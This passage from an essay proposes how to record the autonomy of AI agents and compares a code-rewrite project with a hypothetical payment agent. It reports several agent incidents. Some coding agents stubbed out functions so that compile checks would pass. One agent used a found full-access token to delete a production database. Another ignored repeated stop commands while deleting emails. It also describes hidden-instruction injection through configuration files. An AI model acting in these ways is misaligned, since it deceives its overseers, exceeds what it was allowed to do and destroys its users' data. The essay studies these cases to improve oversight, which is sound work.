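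However, the method makes an agent's level depend on its capability again. An agent that passes easy spreadsheet tasks alone but needs advice on harder ones would be rated L5 on the easy tasks and L3 on the harder ones, with no change to its design. An agent that accepts no help and often fails is L5 by design, but it would never pass and so would get no level.

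## Which properties a scale for general-purpose agents has to record

The same general-purpose agent may rewrite a program and pay a supplier, so its autonomy depends on the job as well as on the software. Failures in the older fields suggest nine properties that a description of such an agent should record, and incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026 suggest four more. The list is an inference from those cases, not an established standard, and a few of its entries could reasonably be merged or split.

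### Who does what, and towards which goal

A description should show how people and software divide each part of the job. One level for a whole machine could not rank the leak-finder against the valve-turner, and payments raise the same problem. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, divides a payment into three layers: working out what the user wants, authorising the payment, and settling it. Language models can give different answers to identical prompts, so Davidovic and Tourpe would use them only in the first layer and leave the other two to fixed rules. Without this division, an agent that only compares prices could get the same level as one that also releases the money.

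The description should also cover whether the agent may set or change goals, or only choose the steps toward them. Clough's aircraft scale blurred this distinction by listing the choice of targets as one more ability. With software, a change of goal can be hard to notice. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. At one stage, the agents had to get all the new code to compile (turn into a runnable program) without errors. Some of them replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones, which removed the errors but also the work those functions were supposed to do. In effect, these agents had replaced the goal of a working program with the goal of no error messages, and nobody had approved the change.

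The record should name the person who has to answer for the result. Levels leave this out, which is why "Level 4" didn't help the court after the Tempe crash. The 2026 ship code, by contrast, requires one master at a time. For payments by agents, Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) suggests dividing accountability between levels of control, such as the wallet that holds the money and the mandate that permits its use, but reports that nobody has settled how. Pinsent Masons quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, who expects consent, disputes and liability for erroneous payments to be among the biggest issues. Naming a person doesn't determine who pays for a mistake, but it gives others someone to call who has the authority to stop the agent. Without a named person, the wallet's provider, the agent's developer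 and its user may each assume that another of them is watching.

### Whether a person can step in soon enough

A supervisor can prevent permanent harm only by acting before it becomes permanent. Counting from the moment the agent makes its mistake, the condition is

t_detect + t_reach + t_understand + t_act < T_irreversible

The four times on the left are how long it takes to notice the mistake, to reach a person who can intervene, for that person to understand the situation, and for their command to take effect. T_irreversible is the time until nobody can undo the harm. Rødseth and colleagues compared similar times for ships, but they start counting when the automation calls for a person. An AI agent may never detect that it needs one, so the sum has to include the time to notice the mistake. This version of the condition is an inference from theirs, and none of the agent scales includes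 it.

Suppose an agent sends €3,000 to the wrong supplier by instant transfer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the money to reach the recipient's account within 10 seconds. An alert appears on the owner's phone after 5 seconds. The owner looks at it 40 seconds later, takes 60 seconds to see what is wrong and needs 15 seconds to send a command. The command goes out after 5 + 40 + 60 + 15 = 120 seconds, which is 110 seconds too late. An owner who reacted twice as fast would still be 52.5 seconds too late, because the alert would take just as long to appear. If the agent's software held every order for an hour before passing it to the bank, T_irreversible would be 3,610 seconds and the owner would have enough time to stop the payment. The recipient might return the money, but the payer can't count on that, and banks have to restore the payer's account automatically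 only when they receive no confirmation that the transfer arrived.

Giving supervisors more time to catch an agent's mistake can be easier than making them react faster. In 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. Customers who deleted a database on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted databases immediately. Railway recovered the data and then added the same 48-hour delay to the interface. The delay left the agent just as autonomous but gave its supervisors two days to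 catch a mistake instead of a few seconds.

Two days may still be too short. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, detection alone takes 63 hours.

A stop command also has to work. Willison (2026) reproduces the messages that Summer Yue sent to OpenClaw, an agent that was deleting her emails. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. She had understood the problem within about a minute, so a faster alert would have made little difference.

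The scale also has to record the longest time an agent may run without contact and what it does when contact fails. The European space standard has each mission specify such times. The Lloyd's Register levels don't record them, so a ship appears more autonomous when its radio breaks. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner's agents once worked from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team slept. The length of a run alone doesn't show whether the agent's owner planned it or forgot about it.

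An AI agent usually has two links that can fail, one to its supervisor and one to the data centre where its model runs. The agent may keep working if it loses its supervisor, but if it loses its model it stops at whatever point it has reached. Gergely mentions that Fable, the model used for the Bun rewrite, was later unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

When one person supervises many agents, waiting for that person's attention adds to t_reach. If three agents need help at once and each case takes five minutes, the third waits ten minutes. The 2026 ship code has no maximum number of ships per operator. Sumner had about 64 agents running at the peak, and together they wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. A person who could check 20 lines a minute would need 65 minutes to check one minute of output. Sumner therefore had at least two other agents review each change, and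 spent most of his own time looking for faults in the process.

Agents with the same model and instructions are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Davidovic and Tourpe list this correlated behaviour among the risks for payments, since a supervisor may get all the calls for help at once. But a single correction can also reach every agent. Sumner added one rule telling the reviewers to reject long excuses for workarounds, and a few hours later the empty stand-ins stopped appearing.

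### Limits, safe states and lasting damage

Operating limits are harder to define for a general-purpose agent than for a self-driving car. Engineers can list the roads, speeds and weather the car should be able to handle. An agent with a web browser and a command line will attempt almost any task someone can describe, so its range of tasks has no natural boundary.

Instructions are a weak limit on what an agent does. Nobody had told the PocketOS agent to delete a database, but according to Abdelwahab it decided that doing so was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Reavis (2026) argues in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* that a policy of changing only development systems is meaningless if the agent can still reach the live ones. The record should therefore list the actions that other software blocks separately from those that people have only asked the agent not to take.

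A familiar type of task can still exceed an agent's limits if it is too large. OpenClaw had worked well on Yue's small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait for approval. She learned that it had passed a limit only when it started deleting emails. An agent may not detect that it has crossed a limit, so a record of its operating limits should identify who or what will detect this.

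The safe state is the other property that is harder to define for these agents, because stopping halfway may itself do damage. A car can pull over, but a ship that stops its engine drifts, and a lot of office work is similarly unsafe to interrupt. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. If its supervisor stops it after 4,000, neither database is complete, and the company's other programs may fail until someone finishes or reverses the job. Depending on the moment, the safest course may be to pause, undo the work or complete the current step.

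Pausing is probably still the best default after an obvious mistake. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going when something goes wrong, and sometimes make it worse while trying to fix it. But a developer can often arrange the work so that stopping is harmless. Sumner could have abandoned his agents' translation of Bun at any point, even after they had translated all the code and none of it worked yet, because they were working on a separate copy and people were still using the old version.

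The record should also show the worst thing the agent has permission to do and whether anyone could undo it. The Pentagon's directive treats a gun that fires at missiles differently from the same gun set to fire at people, and an agent's permissions matter for the same reason. In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to make a small donation to a stranger on social media and sent its entire holding of one cryptocurrency. Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) reports that the agent sent 52 million tokens, a thousand times the amount it intended, and values them at about $250,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the loss at $441,000. Nobody can reverse such a transfer without the recipient's cooperation.

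Average scores hide rare, severe errors. Lassiter and Bent describe an index that gives an agent +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for a misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with 99 good actions and one misuse scores (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. The score is the same whether the misuse was a badly worded search or an action that lost everything in the agent's wallet.

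### Properties that the older scales did not grade

Unlike a car, an agent can start others like itself, so the scale should record how many agents it may start, whether they inherit its permissions, and whether one command stops them all. About two minutes into the first full run on Bun, one agent set some unfinished changes aside, another brought them back, and then an agent ran a command that discards unfinished work. These are all ordinary commands, but they caused trouble because several agents were using them on the same files. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid them.

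Agents can also gain tools or permissions that nobody meant them to have. The PocketOS agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. A list of the tools deliberately given to the agent would have omitted its power to delete the database, so the record needs to include every credential the agent can reach.

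An update or a change in memory can make an agent behave differently while its name stays the same. The Pentagon requires a new review when a weapon's software changes substantially. Liu and colleagues, who give long-term memory their highest risk score, want companies to reassess an agent after any change in its capabilities, tools or setting. Neither rule would have caught the failure in Yue's inbox, where the agent lost an instruction in the middle of a job without anyone installing or changing anything. A record could show which instructions are enforced by separate software, since those would still apply if the agent forgot them.

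The last addition concerns instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. Liu and colleagues cite a weakness that Pillar Security disclosed in March 2025. Attackers could use invisible characters in a configuration file to influence the code that the programming assistants Copilot and Cursor produced. A defaced road sign may confuse a car, but it doesn't normally change the car's destination. The damage depends on what the agent can do after reading the text. A hidden instruction is mostly a nuisance if the agent can only write drafts, but it may let an attacker steal money if the agent can also make payments.

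This entry wouldn't cover manipulation by the people who give the agent its instructions. Liu and colleagues also describe such a case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets in 2025 and the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the attack.

### Two agents at the same level

The Bun agents wrote and saved code without asking. Sumner watched them, corrected their instructions and decided when to merge the result into the main version of the program. They were at roughly L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver, though his frequent corrections partly fit L3.

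A hypothetical payment agent can also be at L4. It reads a small firm's invoices, decides when to pay them and sends instant transfers in euros. It asks for the owner's approval only to pay suppliers it has not paid before, and the owner has set a daily limit of €5,000 at the bank.

| Property | Bun rewrite | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Division of functions | Agents write, review and fix; Sumner merges | Agent chooses payee, amount and date; bank settles |
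| Freedom over goals | Same program in a new language | Decides what counts as a valid bill |
| Responsible person | Sumner | The owner, though liability is unsettled |
| Time before harm is irreversible | Weeks, from merging to wide use | About 10 seconds |
| Time without contact | 11.5 hours overnight | A weekend |
| Agents per supervisor | About 64 | 1 |
| Operating limits | One program, with a very large set of tests | Anything that looks like an invoice |
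| Safe state | Keep using the old version | Stop paying, though bills may fall due |
| Worst permitted action | Add faulty code, which people can remove | Send €5,000 a day to a thief |
| Starting further agents | Yes, through planned workflows | No |
| New permissions | Whatever the shared machine contains | Could raise its own limit if it has full account access |
| Change during use | Sumner edits the instructions | Remembers suppliers' bank details |
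| Untrusted material | Mostly Bun's own code | Every invoice |

People had time to find mistakes in the Bun rewrite, although its dozens of agents and more than a million lines of new code make it look more alarming at first. The agents worked on a separate copy for eleven days, and another 34 days passed between the merge on 14 May and the first version of Claude Code that used the result. The rewrite passed every test on all six platforms but still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. One came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code. It reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. The team has fixed all 19 regressions.

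Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in making the project look good. Gergely also attributes its success to conditions that many companies can't match, particularly a motivated engineer who knew the program well and an extremely robust set of tests. The same agents would be riskier on a program with few tests, but would still be at L4.

The payment agent does much simpler work, but nobody can correct its mistakes in ten seconds, so the bank's limit has to be the main protection. Suppose a forged invoice arrives on Friday evening with hidden text that gives a new account number for a familiar supplier. If nobody checks until Monday morning and the bank applies a limit of €5,000 per calendar day, the thief can collect €20,000 over the four days. European Union law lets the payer choose between a limit per day and a limit per payment. A limit of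 €500 per payment would allow any number of €500 payments until the account was empty.

Banks must also compare the recipient's name with the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before they authorise the transfer. This might catch the forged invoice, if the agent doesn't ignore the warning. Because payers can change their limit at any time, an agent with full access to the account could raise the limit itself. The owner should therefore not give the agent permission to change it.

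Neither the Bun agents nor the payment agent is clearly more autonomous. The Bun agents worked longer before release, with more agents per supervisor, while the payment agent can cause harm faster and is more exposed to strangers. The Bun project needed careful checks before release, and the payment agent needs firm limits before it sends anything.

### A number, a profile, a threshold or a safety argument

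A single number is easy to remember, and an organisation can attach duties to it. Reavis proposes six levels modelled on the levels used for cars. A business owner could approve a Level 1 agent and review it once a year, but a Level 4 agent would need an executive's approval and perhaps a weekly review. An agent could also automatically drop from Level 3 to Level 1 when something looks wrong.

Reavis's levels would separate the two examples, but by the form of approval rather than the possible harm. Level 2 includes carrying out an approved plan to rework a program, much as the Bun agents did, and Level 3 includes approving expenses up to a set amount. If the owner approved a batch of invoices every morning, the payment agent would fall to Level 2, and the money would still be gone ten seconds after each transfer. Reavis notes that Level 3 means something very different for easily reversible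 actions than for financial transactions, and wants a second scale for capability. If legislators need both scales, they lose much of the simplicity that made a single number attractive.

A profile of several ratings, like the table above, shows such differences, but two profiles often can't be ranked. Liu and colleagues address this by putting any agent with at least one high rating in the top tier. If each of their twelve ratings had an independent 10% chance of being high, about 72% of agents (1 − 0.9¹²) would be in the top tier. Real ratings tend to rise together, so the share would probably be lower, but a tier that contains most agents is little help in deciding which to inspect first. Profiles also take work to complete, and companies would be rating their own products.

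Thresholds avoid ranking. The main one in road law is whether someone has to be ready to take over. A comparable rule for agents might require a person to approve an action in advance, or other software to limit it, if the action could cause serious harm and the intervention-time condition fails. This rule would cover every transfer the payment agent makes. It would not cover the Bun agents' work on a separate copy, but it might cover releasing the new version.

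The main problem with a threshold is that people design around it. If payments above €1,000 need approval, an agent can make ten payments of €999, so the rule has to apply to the total. A company could also claim that its supervisor always responds within 30 seconds. Inspectors could test this with an unannounced false alarm at three in the morning, and should judge by the slowest responses, because an average can hide alarms that nobody answered.

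A case-by-case safety argument needs no scale. The developer explains why a particular agent is safe enough for a particular job and gives evidence, much as the 2026 UN rules require of carmakers. This suits unusual projects best. For Bun, the argument could have described the separate copy, the tests, the reviewing agents and the delay before release, which explain its safety far better than "L4" does. But the argument's reliability depends on the people who check it, and the company that writes it wants a favourable answer. It can also go out of date within hours. Sumner changed the agents' instructions several times in eleven days, and a reviewer would have had to decide each time whether the argument still held. Few small firms could afford such reviews for an agent that pays their invoices.

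The most workable arrangement probably combines a profile that records the facts, a few thresholds that trigger duties, and a full safety argument required only for agents whose mistakes could do severe and lasting harm. The public label could then show just whether a person has to be ready to step in, and how quickly. This recommendation is an inference from how the older fields ended up using their scales. Reavis offers his levels as a starting point for discussion, and Liu and colleagues demonstrate theirs on illustrative cases, so there is little evidence yet about which format would prevent the most harm.
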